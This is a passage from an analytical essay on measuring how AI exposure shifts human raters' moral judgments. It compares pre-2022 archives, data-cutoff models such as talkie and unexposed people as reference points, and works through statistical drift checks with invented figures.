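Telling the model which year to write from helps only somewhat. When Chronologic specified a date, the conversational version of talkie wrote prose that seemed about 13 years too modern on average, and the base model's prose seemed about 30 years too modern. Underwood and colleagues point out that a model trained only on old text won't necessarily learn how periods within that text differ, and that talkie was probably trained on more text from the later decades.

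A model with a 2021 cutoff would have a milder version of this problem, since most web text is recent. But if it was trained on Common Crawl snapshots going back to 2013, its judgment of the care-home answer would mix the views of those years with older ones still online. If opinion on a subject changed quickly, the mixture might not match any single year. Putting a date in the prompt may help, but the employer would need to check that changing the date shifts the answers in the right direction.

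### Moral verdicts compared with old polls

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing moral judgment directly. They asked talkie to judge twelve practices and compared some of its verdicts with old opinion polls.

The test's twelve questions came from a pool of about 420 survey questions, mostly from Gallup polls between 1935 and 1969, and another 44 from the General Social Survey. The selection excluded questions that a model with a 1930 data cutoff couldn't understand and questions about facts, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer. The test uses eight Gallup questions and four General Social Survey questions from the 41 that remained. They cover married women's paid work, contraception, the death penalty, hitting children, euthanasia, abortion, interracial marriage, sex before marriage, same-sex relations, women in high office, police permits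 for guns, and the employment of an openly homosexual teacher.

The team turned each question into an unfinished sentence. A 1936 poll asked whether people approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. The new version describes a married woman taking a paying job in those circumstances and ends with "is", so that the model completes the sentence with a judgment. Talkie generated a one-word judgment and then, in a separate step, a reason. The researchers sampled 25 answers to each item and generally used the most common side.

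Small changes in wording had large effects. Talkie took "end a pregnancy" to mean childbirth until the team added "deliberately". When its verdict was followed by "because", Talkie repeated the verdict as the reason, but it gave a proper reason after "The reason is that". It completed sentences about how much the government spends on relief with adjectives such as "large" instead of a moral judgment. The team didn't use the poll results to choose the items, wordings or answers, which removes one way to produce agreement with the polls. But if a model is given only one version of a question about care homes, another version might reverse the answer.

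Talkie's majority side matched the oldest available poll on five of the eight Gallup items. This is weak evidence that it reports the judgments of its period, because coin tosses would match at least five of the eight polls 36% of the time. The usual 95% interval for the true rate of agreement runs from about 24% to 91%. Abortion could arguably be left out, because the 1962 poll asked about a particular case and the model judged abortion in general. That would raise the result to five of seven, but coin tosses would do at least that well 23% of the time.

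All the polls also postdate talkie's cutoff, some by more than thirty years. Opinion may have changed in between, so neither agreement nor disagreement with a 1969 poll on sex before marriage proves whether talkie reports the opinion of its period. Yakura and colleagues recognize this and treat the matches as evidence about the model's "voice", not as a test against opinion in 1930. They also describe the items as contested positions, not a neutral sample of moral topics, so even eight matches out of eight would have shown little about care homes.

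A comparison with a modern model would have made the result easier to interpret. GPT-5.5 took the opposite side from talkie on ten of the twelve items, so they must have disagreed on at least six of the eight from Gallup. GPT-5.5 could therefore have matched anywhere from one to five of the old polls. If it matched five, the polls are no reason to prefer the model trained on old text.

It is also unclear which version of talkie gave the verdicts. Yakura and colleagues write in one appendix that the historical model had no instruction tuning, and in another that participants used an instruction-tuned version. The difference matters because Claude helped train the instruction-tuned version.

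### An experiment on people living now

The comparison with polls was a check on the materials for a larger experiment with 240 people in the United States and Britain. Half of them talked with talkie and tried to predict its verdicts, and half did the same with GPT-5.5. Before and after, they rated on a seven-point scale how much people today and people a hundred years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. Among those who talked with talkie, the average rating of people a hundred years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66, while the rating of people today did not change significantly. The gap they perceived between past and present narrowed by 0.79 points more than it did in the GPT-5.5 group.

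Talking with talkie changed what participants believed about the past, at least for a few minutes, but the experiment doesn't show that their new beliefs were more accurate. Participants often asked talkie about race, homosexuality and women's rights, and its answers may have lowered their opinion of people's kindness in 1930, whether or not those answers were typical of the time. The rater's employer also has reason to be careful about showing raters a frozen model's answers, since they could influence the judgments the model is meant to check.

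Yakura and colleagues set out four requirements for experiments of this kind, and most of them apply equally to a frozen reference. Researchers need to say what material the model's account of the period is based on, because readers will otherwise mistake a partial archive for the opinion of a population. They also need to show that the cutoff holds for the whole system people use, because a modern safety filter or a prompt written in 2026 can affect the answers even when the base model is clean.

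Third, researchers need to record how they wrote the prompts and selected the answers, since those choices can create a contrast between past and present that isn't in the model. Finally, they need to say what the comparison holds constant. Talkie differs from GPT-5.5 in size, style and ability as well as in cutoff, so Yakura and colleagues attribute their result to all these differences combined. They recommend that future comparisons use talkie's modern twin, which would remove most of those differences.

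### What modern models show about simulated survey answers

Many more researchers have tried using present-day models as substitutes for survey respondents. Their results matter here because a data-cutoff model could fail in the same ways even if its training text were clean. *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* (2025) describes earlier findings as mixed.

Models have done best at predicting averages. Varnum told Scientific American about a study that simulated participants in 70 large survey experiments and produced results that had a correlation of about 0.9 with those from real people. But a model can get an average right while getting nearly everyone wrong. If half of a population rates a practice 0 out of 100 and the other half rates it 100, a model whose simulated respondents all answer 50 gets the average right but misses the disagreement.

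Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT answer as different kinds of Americans and compared its ratings of social and political groups with those in a national election survey. The averages were close, but ChatGPT's answers varied less than the real ones, and small changes in the prompt changed their distribution. In their 2025 paper, Underwood and colleagues single out the study's finding that minority opinions in particular were under-represented.

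If the model leaves out minority views, the employer would mistake some long-held opinions for effects of AI. Perhaps 30% of people in 2021 thought an adviser should give the son a plain recommendation. If the model almost always prefers asking the mother first, a rater who has always agreed with that 30% will look as though AI has changed her.

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, found that GPT-3.5 gave practically the same answer every time to some questions about politics and morality. Its answers identified it as conservative in over 99% of runs, and as liberal in over 99% when the researchers reversed the order of the options. On one question they examined further, changing the demographic details in the prompt didn't change its usual answer. GPT-3.5 is an old model and newer ones may be less sensitive to the order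 of options, but reversing the options is an easy check to run on any model.

Newer models can still give very uniform answers. When Yakura and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-5.5 for verdicts, its answers converged on a single word for each item, and in 94 of 300 draws the model commented on the question instead of taking a side. Talkie's answers split between approval and disapproval on euthanasia and on hitting children, which looks more like a population that disagrees. But the researchers checked only which side had the majority, so we don't know whether the split resembles the one among people at the time.

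Most studies also focus on groups. *Simulating Public Opinion* (2025) notes that fewer have tried to predict an individual's answers from facts about their background. An employer could manage without individual predictions, but would need the model to predict the answers of relevant subgroups accurately, such as people who have cared for a parent.

As with Twitter, an error measured on one topic may not carry over to another. Boelaert and colleagues found that models' answers to opinion polls were strongly biased and varied too little, and that the direction of the bias changed unpredictably from topic to topic.

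### The missing test with a 2021 cutoff

None of these studies compares the answers of a model whose training text stops around 2021 with surveys from that year that were not in its training text. *Chrono-sampling* comes close because it compares simulated respondents with the American National Election Studies, a long series of voter surveys. But it uses modern GPT models and relies on prompts to restrict them to an earlier time, so their training text may have included the published results of those surveys.

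The employer could run the missing test. It would be much easier with a 2021 cutoff than a 1930 one, because good surveys exist from around 2021. The builders would need to remove the chosen surveys from the training text, along with any news stories or papers that report them. The cutoff would already exclude results published after 2021. Some questions should be ones nobody had asked before that year, because a model could answer an older question by remembering an earlier result.

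For each question, let sₖ be the share of respondents who chose answer k and mₖ the share of probability the model gives it. A simple measure of error is

d = ½ Σₖ |sₖ − mₖ|.

The measure d is the share of respondents who would have to change their answer for the survey to match the model. If 70% of people said an adviser should ask the mother first and 30% said the opposite, while the model's figures were 90% and 10%, d would be 0.2. The employer should average the model's answers over several wordings and both orders of the options, and report how much they vary. Calculating d separately for carers, older people and other groups would show whether large errors in opposite directions cancel out to give a good overall score.

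A score for d is hard to interpret without a baseline. One baseline is the result of the last survey that asked the same question, which may be hard to beat because opinions on many subjects change slowly. Another is a modern twin of the same size, as with talkie, which would show whether the cutoff makes a difference. Families of models with yearly cutoffs, such as ChronoGPT, allow a stricter check. If each model reports the judgments of its period, the 2015 version should fit surveys from 2015 better than the 2021 version does, at least on questions where opinion changed in between.

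The test would also measure, for each topic, how much people who write online differ from the population, which nobody can do for 1910. A large error could come from the archive or the model. To find out which, researchers could count the opinions in a sample of the training text and check whether the model's figures are closer to that count or to the survey.

Even a model that passed would show only that it can reproduce answers to short questions with fixed options. The reasoning models in Chronologic could recognize most of their own bad answers when they saw them beside an authentic one, although they couldn't write a good answer themselves. Judging the son's letter is harder than answering a survey question, so the employer would also need to test the model against verdicts on whole cases that people had recorded by 2021 and the builders had kept out of the training text.

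## Measuring value drift against a frozen reference

Suppose the care-home rater's employer has an estimate of what people thought in 2021, and finds that its raters now think something else. AI is only one possible reason. Let P be the share of raters who approve of a practice today, and F the frozen estimate of the share of people who approved in 2021. Then

P − F = S + A + M + R,

where S is ordinary social change, A is the effect of exposure to AI, M is the effect of a change in what the question means to people, and R is the error in the reference (the true 2021 figure minus F).

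The employer can observe only the total. Any of the four terms can be negative, so even a total of zero doesn't show that AI had no effect. If AI lowered approval by seven points while ordinary social change raised it by seven, the raters' approval would still match the 2021 figure.

### What each term covers

Ordinary social change can be large even over five years. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who say changing one's gender is morally acceptable has fallen eight points since 2021, to 38%. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that acceptance of five of 20 behaviours, including gambling and birth control, fell six to nine points in a single year. AI may have contributed, since many of the people Gallup polls use chatbots. But Metro Weekly reports that Republicans account for most of the decline on same-sex relations and transgender identity, so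 party politics probably explains more of that decline than AI does.

The employer wants to know the effect of exposure. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured it within single work sessions. They paid 410 people to label passages from recorded community conversations, mostly about vaccines and health. When annotators worked without help, only 40% of the labels GPT-4 had suggested for the main set of passages were chosen by a majority. When annotators saw the suggestions, that share was 81% to 87%, although they were free to reject them. Use of a label for people who based vaccine decisions on data rose from 4 times to 19.

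The share of suggested labels that all five annotators assigned also rose, from 8% to as much as 38%. An employer who monitors raters by how often they agree with one another would have taken this for an improvement. The experiment doesn't show whether the annotators' standards stayed changed after the suggestions stopped.

A question's meaning can change while its wording stays the same. In 2021, most people asked what a good adviser should tell the son would have pictured a social worker or a newspaper columnist. In 2026, many would picture a chatbot. They may accept a plain recommendation from a chatbot, because the son can ignore it or ask again, but still expect a social worker to find out what the mother wants. Approval of plain recommendations would then rise even though nobody's standard for either adviser had changed.

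The reference may also be wrong about 2021, the last year before chatbots. The General Social Survey had relied on face-to-face interviews since 1972, but it moved online in 2021 because of the pandemic, and its response rate fell from well above 50% to 17.4%. NORC's *2021 GSS (Cross-section Study) Documentation and Public Use File Codebook* (2024) warns that apparent changes in opinion that year may come from the new method. Schnabel (2024) found that an apparent decline in intense religion in a survey of this kind arose because distrustful and disconnected people were much less likely to take part. R also includes any mismatch between the people in the reference and the raters, who may be younger and better educated than adults in general.

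The employer can estimate R by testing the reference on other surveys from its period, and can learn something about M by asking people how they understood the question. But a frozen reference can't separate S from A, because both happened after its cutoff.

Predicting S from the trend before the cutoff could give the wrong answer, because trends can change direction. American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022, according to Metro Weekly, or about 1.7 points a year. At that rate it would have reached 78% in 2026, but Gallup found 65%. An analyst who relied on the trend might have attributed the 13-point gap to AI. A series of models with yearly cutoffs, such as the twelve in *DatedGPT* (2026) that run from 2013 to 2024, might supply the trend, but nobody has shown that their outputs accurately reflect public opinion.

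### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. In a 2021 survey of 1,000 people, 40% approved of advisers who recommend a care home without asking what the parent wants. In 2026, 52% of 1,000 exposed overseers approve. The gap is 12 points, and its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 1000 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 1000) ≈ 0.043,

or about 4 points. The luck of who happened to be in the two samples is therefore an unlikely explanation. The margin doesn't allow for anything else, such as a low response rate in 2021.

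Suppose that nobody asked this question in 2021, and the 40% comes from a model with a 2021 cutoff. On 20 surveys it had not seen, the model's typical error was 5 points. The overseers' sample adds a standard error of 1.6 points, so the combined error is √(5² + 1.6²) ≈ 5.2 points. Because 20 surveys give only a rough estimate of the model's typical error, the multiplier for a 95% margin is about 2.1 instead of 1.96, and the margin grows to about 11 points.

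A gap of 12 points barely exceeds that margin. Asking more overseers would hardly narrow it, because the model's error alone accounts for over 10 points. The calculation also assumes that the model is as accurate about care homes as about the subjects of the 20 surveys, and tests of models as survey respondents give little reason to expect that.

A comparison group of living people helps much more. Suppose the employer also questions 1,000 people in 2026 who seem comparable to the overseers but have had little contact with AI, and 47% of them approve. That is 7 points above the 2021 survey, which suggests 7 points of ordinary change. Approval among the overseers is another 5 points higher, a difference linked to AI exposure.

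| Comparison | Gap in points | Margin | What the gap contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers in 2026 and the 2021 survey | 12 | About 4 | All four terms |
| Overseers in 2026 and the 2021 model | 12 | About 11 | All four terms, with a larger possible error in the reference |
| Unexposed people in 2026 and the 2021 survey | 7 | About 4 | Ordinary change, changes of meaning that affected everyone, and error in the reference |
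| Overseers and unexposed people, both in 2026 | 5 | About 4 | The effect of exposure, and any other difference between the groups |

The effect of exposure could thus be anything from less than 1 point to more than 9. The estimate is the difference between the two groups, 52 − 47 = 5, so it doesn't depend on the 2021 figure. But it is right only if the two groups would have had the same figure had neither used AI.

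A frozen record can test that assumption if it distinguishes between kinds of people. Say a larger 2021 survey also asked how keen people were to try new technology. Among the keen, 43% approved of the plain recommendation, against 38% of the reluctant. If the overseers come mostly from the keen and the unexposed group mostly from the reluctant, the effect of exposure is

(52 − 43) − (47 − 38) = 0.

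The two groups already differed by 5 points before ChatGPT was released, and approval rose by 9 points in both, so the estimated effect of exposure is zero. With 1,000 people in each of the four samples, the margin of error on that estimate is about 6 points, so a modest effect is still possible.

### How meanings and thresholds shift

Researchers track changes in word meaning with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that Garg and colleagues used to study stereotypes. They train separate embeddings on text from each period, rotate one set to line up with the other, and measure how far each word has moved. *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky, 2016) applies this method to four languages and two centuries of text. It proposes that rare words change faster than common ones, and that among equally common words, those with many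 senses change faster.

If they are right, an employer who wants a question to last should use common words with one clear sense. But other researchers have questioned some proposed laws of this kind, and *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018) describes the matter as open.

The meanings of words for harm have widened within living memory. The psychologist Nick Haslam calls this "concept creep", and *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* illustrates it with bullying. In the 1970s the word meant children intentionally and repeatedly mistreating someone weaker. It now also covers new kinds of conduct, such as shunning a colleague or posting insults online, and milder conduct, including single or unintentional acts.

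"Abuse" has similarly come to cover emotional abuse and neglect, according to *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention*. So if more people now say that moving a mother against her wishes is abuse, they may think worse of the son than people used to, or they may just use the word more broadly. The employer can find out which by also asking whether the son should have moved her. It could also test how broadly each rater applies such words, which is the purpose of the questionnaire in *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*. M and S are hard to separate here, because someone who starts to call shunning "bullying" has often changed her mind about shunning too.

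A person's threshold can also move because the cases in front of her change. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people a series of dots, from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, participants started to call purplish dots blue. Warning them didn't prevent this, and neither did paying them to be consistent.

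The team then had 84 students act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 proposed experiments. In one ambiguous proposal, researchers would give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it actually causes itching. For some students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4% as they went through the series, and they became more likely to reject the ambiguous ones. Students who saw a steady mix judged ambiguous proposals the same way at the end as at the start.

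This could easily happen to a rater. As AI systems improve and terrible answers become rare, she may start to reject answers she would once have passed. In the dot experiments, making blue dots more common had the opposite effect. So if her employer moved her to a queue of especially bad answers in the second year, that might be why she approved the care-home answer in the third.

Rarity doesn't always broaden a category, though. When abnormalities in medical images are rare, people usually become more reluctant to report them, and *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* cites evidence that the direction of the shift can depend on whether people get feedback after each image. In *Hip fracture or not?*, novices reported fractures more readily when fractures were rare, while experts reported them less readily, though the difference was only just significant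 (p = 0.04). A professional rater has an expert's experience but seldom learns whether she was right, so it is hard to predict which way her threshold would move. The employer should therefore keep the mix of cases constant whenever it measures drift.

### Anchor questions and old cases

Examination boards have a similar problem. In a teaching module on test equating, Kolen (2025) imagines a student who takes a college admissions test twice and scores higher the second time. She may have remembered the questions if they were the same, or the second set may have been easier if they were new. Test equating is a family of methods for making scores on different versions of a test comparable.

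*Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook, describes a design that suits a comparison of 2021 with 2026 because the two groups don't have to be alike. Each group takes a different version of the test, but both answer the same anchor questions. The anchor questions show how far the groups differ, and any remaining difference in scores comes from the versions.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company asked ten questions in 2021 and has since replaced five. On the five it kept, average approval rose from 40% to 46%. The five it dropped averaged 45% in 2021, and their replacements average 55% in 2026. The part of that rise due to the new questions is then

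(55 − 45) − (46 − 40) = 4 points.

This assumes that opinion moved equally on both sets of questions. It also assumes that the anchors still mean what they meant in 2021, which identical wording can't guarantee. Having many anchors helps. If nine move by about 2 points and one jumps by 15, the company should suspect that people now understand the last one differently. But this comparison would miss the problem if AI had changed how raters understand all ten, because no anchor would stand out.

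Even an unchanged question can give a false result when its context changes. In 1986 the US national reading assessment seemed to show that 9- and 17-year-olds read substantially worse than before, while 13-year-olds had slightly improved. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) investigated these questionable results, which officials declined to publish. According to Education Week (1990), a later analysis concluded that the declines probably arose because the assessors had put the 1984 questions in a different context. It advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." Likewise, a question about care homes may get one answer after questions about elder abuse and another after questions about exhausted carers.

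For a rater, the closest equivalent to an anchor question is an old case with a recorded verdict. Examination boards check their markers by having them mark old scripts again. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) explains that the choice of scripts can make markers appear to have drifted when they haven't.

Suppose a rater approves half of all cases and, when she judges them again, repeats 90% of her approvals and 90% of her rejections. Her employer picks 80 old rejections and 20 old approvals for her to judge again. She will approve about 8 of the old rejections and 18 of the old approvals, for a total of 26 approvals instead of the original 20. She will look more lenient only because chance changed her verdict in some close cases.

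Donoghue and Sgammato avoid this by analysing each original verdict separately. They need a second verdict on the old cases from the original period, to show how often people disagreed then. For cases that originally received verdict k, let x̄ₖ be the approval rate today, ȳₖ the approval rate among those second verdicts, and sₖ the standard error of the difference. If wₖ is the share of original verdicts that were k, one of their overall measures is

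E = Σₖ wₖ(x̄ₖ − ȳₖ) / √(Σₖ wₖ²sₖ²).

If there has been no drift, E falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time. Suppose an old set has 250 cases that were rejected and 250 that were approved. In 2021 a second person judged each case, approving 10% of the rejected ones and 90% of the approved ones. Today's raters approve 25% and 92%. E is then about 4, so raters have become more lenient, mostly about cases that people used to reject. We can't tell from the old cases whether AI caused the change.

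### An audit the employer could run

Before the first round, the employer should write down the questions, their order, the scoring rules and how large a change will trigger an investigation, and give a dated copy to an outsider. Otherwise whoever analyses the results can decide afterwards which questions count.

If the employer tests 20 questions and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, it should expect one false alarm per round. Dividing the 5% by 20, to get 0.25% per question, keeps the risk of any false alarm in the round to at most 5%. With 1,000 exposed and 1,000 unexposed people, this sets the trigger at a difference of about 7 points, which the 5-point effect in the worked example would not reach. Lowering the trigger to 5 points takes about 1,800 people in each group, and the employer would still miss an effect of exactly 5 points half the time.

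The trigger should apply to the difference between exposed and unexposed people. If the employer applied it to the raw change since 2021, ordinary shifts as large as those Gallup recorded in a single year could set it off.

The employer also needs a sealed set of old cases that neither the raters nor their AI assistants have seen. Each case should have verdicts from at least two people, all given before 2022. Collections in which many strangers judged the same story, such as Scruples, are a possible source, though an assistant may have been trained on the public ones. With a few thousand cases divided at random into batches, the employer could open a new batch every six months for several years. Reusing a batch would raise Kolen's problem of remembered questions.

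Each batch should contain the same proportions of clear and borderline cases. Raters should judge some standard cases first, because the mix in one block of cases can affect judgments in the next, as *How one block of trials influences the next* reports for images of skin lesions. They should work without the assistant, since the aim is to find lasting changes in their standards. A second group could judge the same batch with the assistant switched on, to measure its immediate influence. Counting how often raters accept its suggestions isn't enough to measure that influence, because *Reactive Writers* found that topics an assistant suggested appeared in people's essays even after the analysis allowed for the text they had accepted directly.

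If the reference is a model, the margin should include its error on unseen surveys about the same subject. The model must stay the same between rounds, which rules out a commercial service that the provider updates. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) offers conversational models with dated cutoffs and fixed, public weights, so an outsider could repeat every measurement.

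Results from examination marking suggest that careful monitoring can limit drift. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that essay markers became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others over the years. The cumulative effect was less than one point on scales that run to several hundred. The company sells test scoring, so it has an interest in reporting stable scores, and its markers follow detailed rules that nobody has written for family dilemmas. Still, large drift among the employer's raters would be unusual compared with these results.

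### Why a 1930 reference is of little use

The longer ago the reference was frozen, the more ordinary change could be mistaken for AI's influence. A rough model is that opinion on a question moves up or down at random by about 2 points a year. After T years it will typically have moved by 2√T points, which is 4.5 points for a reference from 2021 and almost 20 for one from 1930. A 5-point effect of AI would be about as large as the ordinary change since 2021, but only a quarter of that since 1930. Real opinions also follow long trends, as with same-sex marriage, so the model probably understates the ordinary change since 1930.

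Changes in word meaning and model error are also bigger problems with a 1930 reference. In 1930, a "home" for an old person without money often meant a poorhouse, so a son who refused to send his mother to one was refusing something quite different from a modern care home. There are no good surveys from 1930 to test a model against, and talkie often answers as if it were 1860.

A 2021 reference still can't isolate a 5-point effect by itself. But its error is measurable, most of its questions still make sense, and it can show whether the exposed and unexposed groups already differed before chatbots arrived. An American employer worried about the low response rate in 2021 could also use the 2018 General Social Survey, the last one before the survey moved online. On the same rough model, the three extra years raise the typical ordinary change from 4.5 points to 5.7.

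## Frozen records compared with living people unexposed to AI

The care-home rater's employer has three possible sources of judgments that AI hasn't influenced: text from before 2022, a model trained only on such text, and living people who have had little contact with AI. All three can provide judgments about care homes, because families were arguing about the subject long before ChatGPT.

Suppose the rater also judges the replies of an AI companion, a chatbot that people talk to for company. A lonely man writes that he is thinking of telling his brother how bad the winter has been. The companion answers that his brother might not understand, and that he can always tell it instead. The rater must decide whether it is acceptable for an AI companion to encourage a lonely man to confide in it rather than in his family. Many people could receive such a reply. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues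 (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that one in ten American adults uses chatbots for emotional support or advice, and one in five of those under 30. Fewer use them for companionship.

| Task | Pre-AI archive | Data-cutoff model | Living unexposed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question asked at the time | Yes, if the answers survive | Only an estimate | Only what they think now, or remember thinking |
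| Answering a new question | Only by analogy | Yes, after a briefing | Yes, after an explanation |
| Giving reasons | Whatever the writers gave | Plausible ones that change with each attempt | Yes, though people also invent reasons afterwards |
| Asking for clarification | No | Can produce questions, but unreliably | Yes |
| Changing their minds after argument | No | Output changes until someone removes the argument from the prompt | Yes, for good reasons or bad |
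| Representing a population | Only people whose writing survives | Same bias as its training text | Only people who avoid AI |
| Staying unchanged for twenty years | Yes, if someone keeps good copies | Yes, if the weights stay fixed | No |
| Being questioned a million times | Same text every time | Yes, cheaply | No |

If a survey asked about care homes in 2019, its results are better evidence of what people thought then than a model or living people can supply. A model can at best reproduce those results. Living people's memories of 2019 are affected by what has happened since, a problem that *Time Machine Experiments* raises for all living witnesses. So the employer should look for recorded answers about care homes before trying anything else. There are no recorded answers about the AI companion, and any answer will depend on what the person or model takes an AI companion to be.

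### Explaining an AI companion to a frozen model

Text from before generative AI contains only analogies for AI companions. People have long praised priests, doctors and crisis-line volunteers for listening to what people couldn't tell their families. They have also condemned the housekeeper who persuades an old man that his children only want his money.

An archive that ends in 2021 contains slightly more relevant material. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, objected in a 1976 book to proposals to use such programs as psychotherapists. Users of Replika, a companion app released in 2017, discussed it online. But those programs were much less fluent than today's, and most people had never tried one. Someone living now still has to decide whether the companion is more like the priest or the housekeeper, and that choice almost determines the answer.

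A data-cutoff model can respond to the case directly, but only after someone tells it what an AI companion is. A test by Levine and colleagues suggests how well this might work. They showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new ones. With 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved a few, and every correct program was either a simple single line or a small change to an example. In one case, talkie saw a function that encodes text by shifting each letter five places forward, and wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

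A model can therefore make some use of information from after its cutoff, but it stays close to what the prompt contains. This is harmless in a programming test, but in a moral question it gives whoever writes the description a lot of influence over the answer.

One writer might explain that an AI companion is a machine a man can talk with in writing at any hour. It keeps a record of what he tells it, never tires of him and doesn't repeat his troubles to the neighbours. Some lonely men say they have told it about griefs they had never mentioned to anyone.

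Another might explain that it is a machine owned by a company that earns more the longer a man keeps talking to it. It writes as if it were fond of him, but it would write the same way to anybody, and the company keeps a copy of what he says.

Both descriptions are fair and could fit the same product. The first most resembles older passages about confessors and faithful correspondents, and the second resembles those about flatterers and swindlers. A model that continues text in the manner of its training data would probably produce approval of the companion after the first briefing and condemnation after the second. This is a prediction, but talkie has already misread a question about abortion because the question lacked the word "deliberately".

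Putting all the facts into one briefing would help, but the writer would still have to choose between saying that the companion "listens" to the man and saying that it "produces replies", and people today disagree about which is right. The writer's own judgment may also have drifted. If she has talked to a companion every evening for two years, "listens" may seem neutral to her, and her exposure will then affect the answer of a model that was supposed to be free of AI influence.

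*Time Machine Experiments* avoids the problem by using only questions that need no briefing. A poll from 1954, for example, asked about a Supreme Court decision of that year, which no model with a 1930 cutoff could recognize. The researchers instead asked about the underlying practice, teaching children of different races in the same schools. They dropped questions they couldn't restate this way. The rater's employer could similarly ask a frozen model about a paid human companion who discourages a lonely man from writing to his brother. The model would need no briefing, but someone would still have to decide how much of its answer applies to a machine.

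Underwood and colleagues argue that any attempt to talk to the past involves some loss of this kind, and that historical models that converse with us "will have to lose some of their purity". They cite the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who held that historical understanding comes from a "fusion of horizons", a meeting of different worlds that involves reflecting on their differences, rather than from reconstructing an uncontaminated past.

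A historian can accept that loss, because she wants to understand the past and can state what she brought to the conversation. The loss matters more to the employer, because independence from the present is the main reason to use a frozen model. Each sentence added to the briefing makes the model's answer more relevant to the companion but less independent of 2026. Underwood and colleagues also suggest that the first plausible historical chatbots may come from making models reflect more on their own answers rather than from keeping them naive. But the models that do this well today have learned from text written long after 2021.

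The employer can at least measure how much the briefing matters. Let b be a briefing and x the exchange between the man and his companion. Let a be a sentence that approves of the companion's reply, and d a matching sentence that condemns it. The log-probability comparison described earlier for the care-home replies then becomes

v(b) = log π(a | b, x) − log π(d | b, x).

Twenty people who disagree about AI companions could each write a briefing that the other nineteen accept as accurate. If v is negative for all but one of the briefings, the model's disapproval doesn't depend much on who describes the companion. If v is positive for eleven and negative for nine, the employer has learned more about how the briefings affect the model than about the values of 2021.

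A living person can question the briefing. After hearing the first description, she might ask who owns the machine, whether it ever suggests that the man call his brother, or whether the brother has been cruel to him. A data-cutoff model can also generate questions, but current ones don't do it reliably. *Time Machine Experiments* reports that when Yakura and colleagues told talkie to avoid circular reasons, its answers repeated words from the instruction and the reasons stayed circular.

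The person who answers her questions also lives in the present and may mislead her, but she can ask someone else the same question and see whether the answers conflict. She may also want to try the companion for a week before she judges it, after which she will no longer be unexposed. The employer should record her verdict before and after the trial and, if the two differ, ask what changed her mind.

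### Judgments people made and judgments a model computes

A columnist who told a reader in 2015 to ask his mother first was making a judgment, perhaps with her own parents in mind. She put her name to the advice, and readers could write in to object. If a data-cutoff model gives that advice a high probability in a new case, nobody has judged that case, and the probability comes from patterns in a very large number of documents.

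In Res Obscura, Breen describes conversation with such a model as talking to a "simulated collectivity" rather than to one person's consciousness. People in a real group can argue until they notice that they disagree, but a model may combine a bishop's view of family duty with a novelist's view of personal freedom and produce a verdict that both would have rejected. This is one reason to take seriously the claim in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* that these models represent surviving text and not past minds.

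The difference is clearest when someone asks for reasons. For *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura and colleagues sampled 25 of talkie's answers to each question. The verdicts often agreed, but the reasons almost never repeated, so the paper could report a most common verdict but no most common reason. The researchers instead read the samples and picked one reason for each question. If the employer asked a model why the companion shouldn't discourage the man from talking to his brother, it could likewise get 25 reasons and have no way to tell which, if any, explained the verdict.

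People also invent reasons after the fact. But suppose a woman says she objects to the companion because a company profits from the man's loneliness. The employer can ask whether she would still object if a charity ran it. If she would, she has learned that profit wasn't her main reason, and she can look for a better one. The employer could ask a model the same question, but would have to test each sampled reason separately, and the next sample would probably contain a different reason.

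Argument also affects the two differently. If the woman hears that the brother used to hit the man, she may change her mind and remember the point when she judges the next case. A model's output may also change when someone adds this fact to the prompt, but the next conversation starts from the same parameters. The model is therefore a stable record, but nobody can change its answers by argument for longer than a conversation. Even within one conversation, this is difficult with Talkie, which has trouble staying coherent in long exchanges. Openness to argument can also be a disadvantage for people, since the persuasion experiments suggest that a long list of claims can sway them whether or not the claims are true.

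People can reasonably trust a barometer because they have seen whether it rained after earlier readings. A model's predictions could be trusted in the same way, without anyone vouching for them, if there were results to check them against. The employer can compare the model's figures on care homes with surveys from 2021, but no 2021 figure exists for the AI companion. A model is therefore easiest to check on questions that people have already answered, and those are the questions on which the employer needs it least.

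A model's success on old questions is still some evidence that it will do well on new ones that resemble them. If it accurately predicts opinion about several kinds of care home, it will probably do reasonably well on another kind. It is much harder to say how accurately it would predict opinion about a machine that asks a man to confide in it.

Computed judgments are also easier to manipulate than written ones. Someone who wants a model's output to favor AI companions can keep rewording the prompt until it does, then publish only the last version. A person quoting the columnist out of context can use only sentences she wrote, and anyone can look up the rest of the column.

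### Who the unexposed people are

People who never use chatbots may still be exposed to AI. Pew Research Center's *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (2026) reports that 51% of American adults never do. In the same survey, of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 60% said they read the AI summaries that search engines show above their results, and another 10% weren't sure. So at most 30% of adults say they avoid both chatbots and AI summaries, and even they probably read web pages that AI helped to write.

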